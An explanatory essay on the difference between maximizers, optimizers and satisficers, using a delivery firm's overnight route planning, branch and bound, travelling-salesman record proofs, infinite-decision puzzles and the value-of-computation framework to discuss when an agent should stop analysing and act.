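# Maximizers and optimizers: when an agent should keep analysing and when it should act on the best plan it has

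## What maximizers, optimizers and satisficers do

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Choosing well takes analysis, which takes time and money, so an agent has to decide when to stop looking for a better action as well as which action to take. A maximizer stops only when it has proof that no available action is better than the one it has found. An optimizer searches by methods that give no such proof, and it acts when further analysis is not worth the time and money. A satisficer takes the first option that meets a set standard.

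A delivery firm that stops taking orders at six in the evening and sends out its vans at six the next morning has twelve hours to plan its routes. In that time, a program has to decide which parcels go on which van and in what sequence each van makes its stops. A single van can visit twenty stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different sequences, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 77 years to check them all. Good exact programs can easily solve a twenty-stop problem without checking every sequence, but they may fail to find the best plan when there are several hundred stops, a mixed fleet and customers who accept parcels only before nine. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of research on good-enough choice, count scheduling and itinerary problems among the many practical tasks that are intractable, meaning that no efficient method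 exists that reliably finds the best answer once the problem is large.

Planners therefore often turn to heuristics, search methods that tend to find good plans but offer no guarantees. Tabu search, a standard heuristic, starts from a complete plan and tries small changes, such as swapping two stops or moving a parcel to another van. It makes the best of these changes even if the new plan is worse than the old one, so it can move on from a plan that no single change improves. A "tabu" list of recent changes keeps it from undoing them straight away and returning to the same plans. The program also keeps a copy of the best (cheapest) plan it has found so far.

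Suppose the first complete plan is ready at five past six and would cost €2,460 in wages and fuel. That meets the firm's standard of under €2,500, so a satisficer accepts the plan and stops searching.

An optimizer keeps going, because at that hour a little more computing saves a lot. By eight o'clock its best plan costs €2,180. The cost is now falling so slowly that another hour would save perhaps €4, while keeping the loading crew waiting for a plan costs €30 an hour. The optimizer therefore stops and prints the routes.

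A maximizer is still running at twenty to ten, when it finds a plan for €2,171, the cheapest there is. It keeps searching because it stops only once it has proved that no plan is cheaper. At six in the morning it still has no proof, and the vans are still in the yard. A real firm would cut the program off at six and use the best plan it had, but it would then not be running a maximizer, because a deadline would have ended the search.

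To compare the three conditions, let *A* be the set of available plans, *v(a)* the value of plan *a*, and *b* the best plan so far.

- The maximizer stops when it has proved that *v(b)* ≥ *v(a)* for every *a* in *A*.
- The optimizer stops when the rise in *v(b)* that it can expect from more analysis no longer exceeds the cost of that analysis.
- The satisficer, with standard *k*, stops at the first *a* for which *v(a)* ≥ *k*.

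Maximizers, satisficers and optimizers need different knowledge. A maximizer must establish something about every plan in *A*, including plans it has never looked at. A satisficer needs only the value of the plan in front of it. An optimizer needs a forecast of how its own search will go, which is the difficult part of the approach.

### Where the distinction comes from

This contrast between maximizers and optimizers comes from a comment thread on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (2015), a short post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Armstrong complained that a standard alone doesn't determine which of many acceptable actions a satisficer will take. One commenter responded with the chess champion Emanuel Lasker's maxim that a player who sees a good move should look for a better one. The commenter wrote that maximizers do this until they can prove they have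 found the best move, while satisficers play a good move when they see one.

A second commenter disagrees, arguing that many situations may have no optimal path, that the situation changes during the search, and that spending resources on a proof doesn't maximize anything. In this commenter's view, real maximizers act "when the EV of analyzing actions becomes lower than the current most valuable path" (EV is expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

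In a friendly reply, a commenter agreed that the description holds if the cost of analysis is part of what the agent is trying to maximize, but considered such agents a special case. The commenter said they are usually called "optimizers", as in "metaheuristic optimization", the branch of computing that includes tabu search. The same commenter gave the example of the delivery firm, arguing that nobody should spend five years finding the perfect assignment of packages to trucks that leave tomorrow morning. The commenter also pointed out that an agent that has proved its plan is the best already knows that more analysis can gain it nothing, so whenever a maximizer stops, an optimizer in its place would stop too. They differ earlier in the evening, when the maximizer keeps analysing even though the expected saving no longer justifies the wait.

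Another objection in the thread was that resource costs matter to an agent whether or not its objective includes them. The respondent conceded that the "maximizer" need not be a general intelligence, and said they were thinking of things like CPLEX, a commercial program for solving mathematical optimization problems. Most of the disagreement came from the two sides having different kinds of agent in mind. When CPLEX is given a map and told to minimize kilometres, its own running time is not part of the problem. But a delivery firm loses parcels or customers when the plan comes late, even if its objective doesn't mention lateness. The objection therefore applies to firms but not to solvers, so it is useful to have separate words for the two.

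In the thread, the word "optimizer" combined two ideas. The first is that the agent searches by heuristics, with no guarantee of finding the best plan. The second is that it decides when to stop by weighing the benefit of more analysis against the time and resources it would use. Neither implies the other. A program that runs tabu search all night until an alarm goes off at six uses a heuristic but weighs nothing, and it would run just as long if its last improvement had come at seven in the evening. A dispatcher who switches off an exact solver at nine, because the saving still possible is at most €10, weighs the benefit of continuing but is using a method that can prove a plan optimal. An optimizer in the full sense combines the two. The second feature does more to explain when it acts, and an agent with a very good heuristic can still be very bad at judging when to stop.

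### What to compare with what

The second commenter's slogan needs correcting before anyone uses it to design an agent. Suppose the best path so far is worth 100, and another hour of analysis would add 5 on average, before subtracting 1 for the analysis itself. Should the agent act or analyse?

Taken literally, the slogan cannot be right, because an agent following it would think less when more was at stake. It compares the value of analysing, 5, with the value of the current path, 100, and since 5 is less than 100, the agent acts. By the same rule, an agent with a plan worth a million would refuse an hour of analysis that would gain it 50,000 and lose it 1.

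On the other reading, the value of analysing includes the value of everything that follows from it, including the final action. An agent that analyses first can still take its path worth 100. It expects to gain 5 from the analysis and loses 1 by doing it, so analysing is worth 104. That is more than 100, so the agent analyses. The commenter may well have meant this, but the wording is ambiguous.

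The agent should compare acting now with analysing first and then acting. Both options include the 100, so it cancels out, leaving an expected gain of 5 from analysing against a loss of 1.

An hour of analysis that adds 5 on average might have a one-in-ten chance of finding a path worth 150 and a nine-in-ten chance of finding nothing better. Most such hours look wasted afterwards, but the agent was still right to spend them. Once the hour is over, the 1 it used up is gone whatever the agent does next, so the agent should decide afresh whether to continue. If the next hour would add only 0.5 on average and use up another 1, the agent should act.

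The value of the current plan can be a reason to hurry in one case, when delay reduces it. Suppose each hour of delay takes a tenth off the value of whatever the agent finally does, perhaps because customers are drifting away. An hour of analysis then yields nine tenths of 105, minus the cost of 1, which is 93.5, so the agent should act at once on its plan worth 100. Without such a loss, the agent has no reason to hurry just because 100 is more than the 5 it would gain by analysing.

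### Simon's satisficer

The idea of the satisficer is some sixty years older than that comment thread. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who surveys every alternative and picks the best, with a chooser who has the information and computing power that people and other organisms really have. A year later he named the behaviour "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

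Simon's model has two parts. An aspiration level divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the chooser examines alternatives one after another until one is satisfactory, then takes it. Simon compared this with checking whether a plan is feasible in linear programming (the mathematics of planning under limits). For example, a delivery planner who already has to respect the size of the vans and the drivers' hours can add the requirement that the plan cost less than €2,500, then accept any plan that meets every limit.

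The method can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried it on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where he estimated that there were about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves. By looking only for clearly won positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The trial was rough, and it did not measure how good the chosen moves were.

Simon argued that choosers in general do not know the costs of searching, and that satisficing is useful because it works without that knowledge. He anticipated the economist's objection that a satisficer is only an optimizer who has counted the cost of searching. If the chooser could measure both the pay-off and the cost of finding alternatives on one scale, he agreed, one could speak of the optimal degree of persistence. Simon's argument applies to the delivery firm's optimizer, which, unlike the satisficer, claimed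 to have stopped at the right moment. It stopped at eight because of two estimates, €4 and €30, so if the €4 was a guess, that claim was a guess as well.

With a limit of €2,500, the satisficer missed a saving of €280 that two more hours of computing would have found. With a limit of €2,100, it would have searched forever, because no plan that cheap exists. Simon's remedy was to raise the standard when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are not. This frees the satisficer from an impossible standard, though Simon called it a "vague principle" and did not say how fast the standard should change.

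If the firm has promised delivery by noon and cares about nothing else, a satisficer and a maximizer will both accept the first plan that gets the parcels there by noon, because no other plan can be better. If the firm also cares about fuel, the two differ again, because some on-time plans use less fuel than others.

According to Artinger and colleagues, satisficing typically does worse than calculating the best choice when the chooser knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but it can beat far more elaborate methods when nobody can foresee the outcomes or there are too many alternatives to work through. They also report that Simon came to think "best so far" summarized his idea better than "good enough". With a fixed standard, both phrases describe the same option, because the first option to meet the standard must be better than all the earlier ones that fell short.

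### Other uses of the words

Most economists and psychologists do not distinguish between "maximizer" and "optimizer". In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) writes of economic actors who "maximize" and of "optimizing" entrepreneurs, and means the same thing by both. Artinger and colleagues likewise contrast satisficing with "utility maximization" in one sentence and with "optimization" in another. Economists who write that a firm optimizes usually mean that it reaches the best outcome open to it, without suggesting that it stopped early. Psychologists use "maximizer" for a person who tends to keep searching for the best, and they measure this tendency by questionnaire. Some writers on LessWrong use "optimizer" for any process that improves things step by step, whether or not it takes cost into account.

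In the same lecture, Simon also used "satisfice" in a wider sense. He described two options for people who build decision tools for managers. They can simplify the world until they can compute an exact optimum for the simplified version, or they can keep more of the real world and accept a decision that is good enough. He called both satisficing, and thought neither was better in general. By that usage, a delivery firm that assumes every street takes the same time at every hour, and then proves its routes are the best under that assumption, is satisficing in the real world even though it is maximizing within its model.

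This confusion is worst for the rule of weighing the gain from further search against its drawbacks. Ten days after Armstrong's post, David Althaus's *In Praise of Maximizing* (2015) defended people who search for the best. A commenter proposed searching until the estimated drawbacks of continuing outweigh the estimated gain, and held that this was neither satisficing nor maximizing. Another reader called it satisficing, since "good enough" can apply to a search as well as to its result. The first commenter replied that it could just as easily be called maximizing, with net gain as the quantity to maximize. Neither disputed when an agent following the rule would stop.

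## Deciding whether proof of the best action is worth its cost

The delivery firm's maximizer found the cheapest plan at twenty to ten and spent the rest of the night trying to prove that nothing was cheaper. Those extra hours could not have improved the routes and could only have confirmed that there was no better plan to find. How much computing time such a proof takes depends on the method the program uses.

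### How branch and bound produces a proof

Measuring every route would prove which is shortest, but it would take far too long. The usual method, branch and bound, rules out whole groups of routes at once. It tracks the length of the best route found so far and a lower bound, which is a length the program has proved no route can be shorter than. The difference between them is the optimality gap. When the gap reaches zero, the best route found so far is the shortest possible.

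Take a van that leaves its depot, makes four stops and returns. The distances in kilometres are:

| | Depot | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | – | 6 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| A | 6 | – | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 7 | – | 12 | 10 |
| C | 13 | 9 | 12 | – | 8 |
| D | 14 | 14 | 10 | 8 | – |

There are twelve round trips, if a route and its reverse count as one. The program first needs a route to improve on. Driving to the nearest unvisited stop each time gives depot–A–B–D–C–depot, which is 44 km.

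Next it needs a lower bound. Every round trip uses two links at each place, one to arrive and one to leave, and together they are at least as long as the two shortest links there. The two shortest links add up to 14 km at the depot, 13 at A, 15 at B, 17 at C and 18 at D, for a total of 77 km. This total counts each link twice, once from each end, so no route can be shorter than half of it, or 38.5 km. Since all the distances are whole numbers, the bound rises to 39 km, and the gap is 5 km.

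The program then picks a link, say A–B, and splits the twelve routes into six that use it and six that don't.

1. **Routes without A–B.** The van has to use the next-shortest links at A and B, which raises the bound for this group to 41 km. The links behind this bound also happen to join up into a complete route, depot–A–C–D–B–depot, which is exactly 41 km long. The program has a new best route, and nothing else in the group can beat it.
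2. **Routes with A–B.** The bound here is still 39 km, so a shorter route could be hiding in this group. The program splits it again, by whether the route also uses the link from the depot to A.
3. **Routes with both links.** These cannot use the link from the depot to B as well, because that would close a loop and leave out C and D. The shortest links that remain give a bound of 44 km. The program discards the group.
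4. **Routes with A–B but without depot–A.** The bound is again 44 km, and the program discards these too.

The gap fell from 5 km to 2 km when the program found a better route, and then to zero when it ruled out the last two groups and the bound rose to 41 km. The program proved that the shortest route is 41 km after measuring only two of the twelve complete routes.

Programs for large problems use much stronger bounds. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, an account of a record proof, explains the standard approach. The program allows a route to use a fraction of a link, such as half a road, as long as the fractions obey rules that every real route obeys. One rule is that the fractions of the links at each stop add up to two. Linear programming finds the shortest of these fractional routes, and no real route can be shorter, because real routes obey the same rules. The program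 then adds more rules, known as cutting planes, to exclude fractional answers and raise the bound. It also branches, as in the example.

### The gap as a ceiling on what more searching can save

Suppose the firm checks a longer run in progress and finds a best route of 412 km and a proven lower bound of 400 km. The shortest route must be between those two lengths, so further searching can save at most 12 km, or 2.9% of the route. If driving costs €1 per kilometre, that is at most €12. Another hour of searching that costs €20 would lose money, even if it were certain to find the shortest route.

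The €4 saving that made the firm's optimizer stop at eight o'clock was only a forecast, while the €12 is a proven limit.

However, the firm can use the ceiling only to justify stopping. If an hour cost €5 instead of €20, a ceiling of €12 wouldn't settle whether to continue, since the hour might save nothing. The firm would need to estimate how much the hour was likely to save. Part of any gap may also come from a weak bound. In the four-stop problem, the first gap was 5 km, but there were only 3 km to save.

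A bound can also show that no plan meets a satisficer's standard. For the satisficer with a limit of €2,100, a proven lower bound of €2,150 on cost would have made this clear at once, and the firm could have raised the limit.

For some problems, nobody has proved which solution is best, only that the best one found so far is close to optimal. One example is the World TSP, a challenge to find the shortest tour of places all over the globe. According to the University of Waterloo, a lower bound from June 2007 shows that Keld Helsgaun's best tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. That would be about 190 metres on a 412 km delivery route. The bound was still the best known when the university updated its page in October 2025, and few people planning a journey would pay to improve it.

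### Tabu search on the same map

Tabu search can start from the same 44 km route. In this example, each step swaps two stops, and the tabu list blocks the reverse swap for a while.

1. Starting from the order A–B–D–C, the best of the six possible swaps exchanges B and C. This gives A–C–D–B, which is 41 km.
2. The best swap now would be B and C again, back to 44 km, but the list blocks it. The next best exchanges A and D and gives 46 km, so the program makes that swap and keeps a copy of the 41 km route.
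3. Swapping A and D back is now off limits as well, so the program exchanges A and B, for 47 km. It carries on like this until a timer or a person stops it.

The search found the shortest route in one step and then moved away from it, with no sign that it had succeeded. The routes it has tried so far are 44, 41, 46 and 47 km long, and these results would be the same if an untried route were 40 km long.

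If tabu search runs overnight without improving a route, a planner has good reason to think that the route is hard to beat. But tabu search never produces a lower bound, however long it runs, so the planner can't tell how much better another route could be. To limit that uncertainty, the planner can combine tabu search, which supplies the best route so far, with an exact program that works on the bound.

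### What record proofs have cost

Researchers have used this combination on very large cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of places. These cases show that proving a route is the shortest can take much more computation than finding it.

One travelling salesman problem comes from a chip design at Bell Laboratories and has 85,900 points. The University of Waterloo lists the record tours by date, starting with one that David Johnson found in June 1991. Fourteen improvements followed, which together shortened the tour by less than 0.1%. The last came on 2 May 2004, when Helsgaun used his heuristic program, LKH, to find a tour of 142,382,641 units. No shorter tour exists, but nobody had proved that yet. The proof ran from February 2005 to April 2006 and used about 136 CPU years (a CPU year is one processor running for a year), according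 to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. The list of records doesn't give the computing time used to find the tour.

In December 2024 William Cook of the University of Waterloo sent Helsgaun a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. An hour later Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days of walking. Within four days, three independent runs had reached that length. The team then worked until March 2025 to prove that it was the shortest possible, using Concorde, an exact solver based on cutting planes and branch and bound. The tour from the first hour was already within 0.09% of the optimum, and the months spent on the proof did not shorten the tour from the second day.

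| Problem | Finding the best tour | Computing time for the proof | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85,900 points on a chip | May 2004, 13 years after the first listed record | about 136 CPU years | 14 months |
| 40,426 Japanese convenience shops | 16 hours | about 43 CPU years | 2 months |
| 81,998 Korean bars | by the second day | about 44 CPU years | 3 months |

The times for finding the Japanese and Korean tours are elapsed hours on however many processors Helsgaun used, so they don't compare exactly with CPU years. The proof times for those two tours are also rough estimates. Even so, the difference between the time to find a tour and the time to prove it optimal is enormous.

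The size of a problem is a poor guide to how much computing its proof will take. Proving the best tour of 49,687 British pubs took the same group about 250 CPU years and 18 months, although that tour had far fewer stops than the Korean one. For the Korean tour, the team put much more work into choosing each split, testing sixteen candidates each time, and the search needed 2,121 subproblems, compared with 557,271 for the pubs. The team asks whether it was just lucky with the Korean tour, and it cannot run enough trials to find out. Anyone who starts a long proof has to accept that the computing time is uncertain.

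Small problems can take very little computing time to solve optimally. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports an optimal walking tour of 383 mountain peaks, computed in 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer.

### A proof is about a model

The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* says the Korean tour is the shortest possible "when measured with the OSRM times", which are walking times estimated by the OSRM routing software. The original data covered 90,680 bars, but some had identical coordinates, possibly because they were on different floors of the same building. The team had no easy way to measure time on stairs and lifts, so it kept only one bar at each set of coordinates. The proof therefore doesn't establish the best order for visiting all 90,680 bars.

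Even for the bars that remain, the proof is more precise than the walking times it relies on. The tour from the first hour was 13,813 seconds longer than the optimal one, or about a sixth of a second per leg. Nobody can predict walking times in a city that precisely, so the first-hour tour could turn out to be faster in practice.

The delivery firm has the same problem with its 12 km gap. If the map makes every road 5% too short, the ranking of the routes doesn't change, so the proven best route is still the best. If the map is wrong about particular roads, the proven best route may only look short on the map. Closing the gap makes sense only when the model is accurate enough to show which of the remaining routes is shortest.

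A model also determines which actions are available. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that when an agent's tasks are open-ended, no available plan is best. He imagines an office robot that has to take a copy of a document to either of two offices. Office 1 is easier to reach, so delivering there is better than delivering to office 2. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than only delivering to office 1, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still. Someone can always add another useful errand, so every plan has a better alternative, and a robot that adopts a plan only if no other plan is better will never adopt one.

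Leaving plans that bundle unrelated errands out of the comparison could exclude the better plan. In Pollock's example, a truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both at once and risk its springs, or make two trips. Two trips may well be better, but that plan bundles two errands, so the restriction would exclude it. Comparing plans for an agent's entire future would avoid the difficulty, since there is nothing left to add to them. However, an agent that can distinguish only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for about 10⁹⁰ situations.

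Pollock instead proposes merging everything the agent has already decided to do into a "master plan", and judging a new plan by whether it improves the master plan. The agent then has to compare the result with what it has now, rather than prove something about every possible plan. Pollock accepts that optimal plans can exist when the task is narrow enough, and gives a mail-delivery robot as a likely example. The firm's evening problem is narrow in the same way, because its list of parcels and vans is fixed. His argument applies more to an agent such as a rover exploring an unknown planet, which keeps acquiring new goals.

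### When no action is best

Some problems have no best action even when the agent knows everything about them. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes an example from a 1983 paper by Pollock, in which a bottle of EverBetter wine keeps improving forever. There is no best time to drink it, because the wine would always be better later.

Whatever date the owner considers for opening the wine, the next day is better, so no date passes the maximizer's test. A faster computer wouldn't help, because there is no best date to find. An owner who waits for the best date never drinks the wine, and does worse than someone who opened it on the first evening.

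Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a family of such puzzles. They hold that when no option is best, there is no single answer to what to do, although the options can still be ranked. For example, drinking in year ten is better than drinking in year nine, and never drinking comes last. They suggest that a vague guideline such as "pick a large number" may be useful if the value has an upper limit.

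Suppose the wine is worth 100 − 100/*t* after *t* years. It never reaches 100, but it is worth 90 after ten years and 99 after a hundred. Like a lower bound on the length of a route, the limit of 100 shows how much improvement is still possible, so an owner who drinks the wine at 99 knows that waiting longer could have added at most 1. If the value grows without limit, there is no maximum to approach. A satisficer does well here because any standard the owner sets, though arbitrary, will lead to the wine being drunk.

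Counting the cost of waiting sometimes restores a best date. If storage takes 1 a year off the value, drinking the first wine after *t* years is worth 100 − 100/*t* − *t*, which is highest at ten years, when it is 80. This works only because the wine's improvement slows down. If a wine gained 2 every year, its value after storage would rise by 1 a year for ever, and an optimizer would never drink it either.

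Keeping to a date is a separate difficulty, because when the chosen day arrives, the next day still looks better. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Eve and an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. Whatever else she takes, each extra piece leaves her better off. If she decides piece by piece, believing that no choice affects the later ones, she takes them all. Resolving to stop at a million doesn't help, because piece 1,000,001 is still worth taking when she gets to it. She needs a way to make her decision irreversible. The owner of the wine could do this by giving the bottle to a friend, with instructions to serve it on a fixed date.

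On their view, an Eve who cannot bind herself may be perfectly rational and still come to ruin. This defence relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects that principle and argues that it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. A program's designer can leave this dispute open and give the program a deadline it cannot change.

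### When proof is worth paying for

Proof is worth having when it takes almost no time or money to get. If an exact program can find the best plan for one van and prove it is the best within a second, the firm has no reason to skip the proof.

For harder problems, proof is easier to justify when the firm will use the answer many times. A gap of 12 km leaves at most €12 to save if a van drives the route once, but up to €3,000 a year if it drives the route 250 days a year. At €20 an hour, that would pay for up to 150 hours of computing. This assumes that the stops stay the same. If the parcels change every night, each proof is out of date by the following evening. A single expensive decision can justify the same effort, since a gap of 2.9% on a €10 million cable network leaves up to €290,000 to save.

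These calculations are all about finding a better plan. An agent that already has the best one, as the Korean team did on the second day, gains only certainty from further computing. That certainty can be worth a lot to someone who has to convince other people. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) published their proof as a file that others could check. The file contains the tour, the tree of splits, and the data that establish a lower bound on length for each group of tours at the end of the tree. Every bound is above 142,382,640, and all tour lengths are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

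The check took 568.9 hours on the type of processor on which the 136 CPU years are based, roughly one two-thousandth of the computing time. Applegate and colleagues also used arithmetic that adds and subtracts without rounding, because rounding often makes ordinary solvers return slightly invalid answers. A contractor who had to show a client that no cheaper network existed could hand over the same kind of file, and the client would not have to trust the contractor's software.

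Proving some answers can also make it reasonable to act on others without proof. A proof in November 2024 showed that Helsgaun's tour of the Japanese shops was optimal, and this was partly why the team was confident about his Korean tour months before proving it. The delivery firm could test its own heuristic the same way by taking twenty past evenings, letting an exact program work on each of them over a weekend, and comparing the plans it used with the proven bounds. If every plan cost at most 1% more than its bound, the firm would have good reason to use whatever plan tabu search found for similar vans on similar evenings.

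## Estimating the value of one more step of analysis

A firm that doesn't require proof that its plan is optimal still has to decide how long to search. The optimality gap can justify stopping but not continuing, so the firm also needs to estimate how much another hour of search would improve the plan it finally uses, minus the cost of that hour. This estimate is called the value of computation.

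### From information to computation

The calculation began as a way to price information, worked out by Ronald Howard in 1966. Suppose an oil company can drill at a site or sell it, and a survey would show how much oil is there. The survey is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the company's decision to drill or sell.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits J. E. Matheson with extending the idea from information to computation in 1968. That same year, I. J. Good independently proposed it as a way to control search in chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed it into a theory of how a program should choose its own computations. They set out the full theory in 1991 and tried it on Othello.

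A delivery planner's position differs a little from the oil company's, because the map and the parcel list already determine what every route costs. But the planner doesn't know those costs until someone calculates them, so an agent can assign probabilities to their possible values, just as it can for the amount of oil.

To value a computation, the agent compares two quantities. One is the expected value of the action it would take now. The other is the expected value of the action it would take after seeing the result, averaged over all the results it might see. If *r* is the result of computation *c*, and *U(a)* is the value of action *a*, then

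value of *c* = E*ᵣ*[ max*ₐ* E(*U(a)* | *r*) ] − max*ₐ* E(*U(a)*) − cost of *c*

The two maxima are equal unless some result would change the agent's choice. A computation that cannot change the choice therefore has no value, even before subtracting the time and resources it uses, however much the agent learns from it.

### What a single computation is worth

Suppose plan A is certain to be worth 100. Plan B is worth 110, 90 or 70, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its expected value is 84. An agent that had to act now would choose A. One computation would reveal exactly what B is worth.

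The agent would switch to B only if the answer were 110. That answer has a probability of 0.2, and switching would gain 10, so the computation adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. The agent should run the computation if doing so reduces the payoff by 1, but should take plan A if it reduces the payoff by 3.

The agent could learn a lot about B from a computation that is still worth nothing, because it would choose A whatever the result. This is true of a computation that could only distinguish a value of 90 from a value of 70. It is also true of one that only showed whether B was worth 70, because even if that were ruled out, B would be worth 98 on average, which is less than A.

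An accurate test can also be worthless. Suppose a quick test for whether B beats A is right nine times in ten, whatever B is worth. The probability of a yes is 0.26, and many of those yeses are false alarms. After a yes, B is therefore worth exactly 100 on average, the same as A, so the agent gains nothing by switching.

The value of a computation also depends on the alternative. The next table keeps B as it was and changes what A is worth.

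| Value of A | Choice without computing | Average gain from revealing B |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | B | 0 |
| 75 | B | 2.5 |
| 84 | either | 7 |
| 100 | A | 2 |
| 110 | A | 0 |

The gain is greatest when the two plans look equally good, and it disappears when one is certain to be better. If a step of analysis reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should compute when A is worth between 72 and 105. Hay and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When an agent adds an option of known value to a problem, the values for which it should keep computing form a single range. Unless that range is empty, it includes the expected value of the best other option.

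The alternative can change which computation to run. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances, and revealing either costs 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent would take option 2, which averages 1. Revealing option 2 gains nothing, because even 0.25 beats option 1's average of zero, while revealing option 1 gains 0.25 on average before the cost. Now add a third option that is certain to be worth 1. Revealing option 2 now gains 0.375, because the agent can take the third option if the answer is 0.25. That is more than the 0.25 from revealing option 1, so the agent should reveal option 2. An agent therefore can't give each computation a fixed score and always run the highest-scoring one.

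### When information is free

None of the gains in these examples is negative. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free information before choosing never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility (expected value as the agent itself judges it).

The proof starts with the action the agent would have taken without looking, which it can still take whatever it learns. Averaged over everything the agent might learn, that action is worth the same as before. Choosing the best action for each result does at least as well on average, and does strictly better if some possible result would make another action better.

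The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Looking costs nothing, including time.
- The agent has consistent probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence), and knows that it will.
- It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.
- Looking doesn't change which actions are available or what they are worth.

The last of these fails if, for example, a seller notices a buyer's research and raises the price. The theorem is also about averages, so a particular piece of evidence can still lead the agent to a worse action than it would have chosen without that evidence.

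The theorem is also harder to apply to computation, because an ideal agent would already know the result of every calculation and would never need to run one. To apply the theorem, an agent has to treat unknown results like unknown facts and revise its estimates correctly when it gets them. Real programs often have biased estimates, and then more analysis can make the choice worse.

For most agents, the most important assumption is the first, that analysis uses no time or other resources. When analysis does use them, the theorem guarantees only that the gain before subtracting their value is not negative, and the agent still has to find out whether the gain exceeds that value.

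### Where looking one step ahead fails

The simplest way to use the value of computation is to estimate it for each available computation as if that computation were the last, run the one with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise act. This one-step rule gives the right answer for plans A and B above, where a single computation reveals everything. It can fail when the agent needs several results before it would switch plans.

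Suppose plan A is worth 95, and plan B's value is the sum of two parts. Each part is worth 0 or 60 with equal chance, independently of the other, and the agent can reveal either part for 2. B is worth 60 on average, so without revealing either part, the agent would take A.

If the agent reveals one part and finds 60, B is worth 90 on average, which is less than 95. If it finds 0, B is worth 30 on average. Neither result changes the choice, so the computation has a value of −2 under the one-step rule, and the agent stops.

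A better policy reveals the first part, and reveals the second only if the first is 60. With probability 1/4 both parts are 60 and B is worth 120, which is 25 more than A, so the policy gains 6.25 on average. Revealing the first part always subtracts 2, and revealing the second subtracts another 2 half the time, for an average of 3. The net gain over acting at once is 3.25.

The quick test that was right nine times in ten has the same property. One yes only brings B's average level with A's, so running the test once gains nothing. If the errors are independent, two yeses raise B's average to about 108, so running the test twice gains 1.44.

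Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop too early but never continues too long, because whenever it runs a computation, the best possible policy would run one too. They also prove that stopping is right if the rule would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to. The two-part plan does not meet this condition. If the agent learned that one part was 60, the rule would analyse the other, since doing so would then gain 12.5 on average and use up only 2.

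Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning to select computations* that the rule is exactly right when each computation adds less than the one before. The delivery firm's search may fit this pattern from hour to hour, with large savings at first and small ones later. It doesn't fit from swap to swap, because tabu search often has to pass through several worse plans before it reaches a better one. The firm would therefore do better to estimate the value of a whole hour of searching than that of a single swap.

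Evaluating several steps together in this way is a crude remedy. For the two-part plan, an agent that commits to getting both results gives up 4 to gain 6.25. This is better than stopping, but it wastes 2 whenever the first part turns out to be 0.

### Treating the analysis as a decision problem

Hay and colleagues describe the whole course of an analysis as a decision problem of its own, which they call a metalevel decision process. It has these parts:

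- A state is the list of results the agent has seen so far.
- In each state, the agent can run another computation or stop.
- Each computation costs a fixed amount and leads to a new state, with a probability that depends on the results so far.
- When the agent stops, it receives the expected value of the action that now looks best.

An agent can solve a small process of this kind by working backwards from the end. For the two-part plan, it would reason as follows.

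1. **The first part is 60.** Stopping is worth 95. Revealing the second part leads to 120 or 95 with equal chance, which averages 107.5, or 105.5 after the cost of 2. The agent should continue.
2. **The first part is 0.** B can't be worth more than 60, so the agent should stop and take 95.
3. **The agent has seen nothing yet.** Revealing the first part leads to 105.5 or 95, which averages 100.25, or 98.25 after the cost. Stopping is worth 95, so the agent should reveal it.

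The one-step rule missed 3.25, the difference between 98.25 and 95. Russell and Wefald's full definition of the value of computation already includes such follow-up steps, because it assumes that the agent continues in the best possible way after the computation.

The process also implies that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information about the two-part plan is worth 6.25, so at a cost of 2 per computation the limit is 3.125 computations, while the best policy averages 1.5.

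Sometimes the number of steps worth taking also has a firm maximum. Suppose success is worth 1, and the agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It can simulate the second option any number of times. Hay and colleagues show that after *n* simulations, one more can add at most 0.25/(*n* + 3) to the expected value of the choice. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001, the agent should stop under the one-step rule after 247 simulations, whatever their results, and the same is true at every later point. The best policy therefore never runs more than 247.

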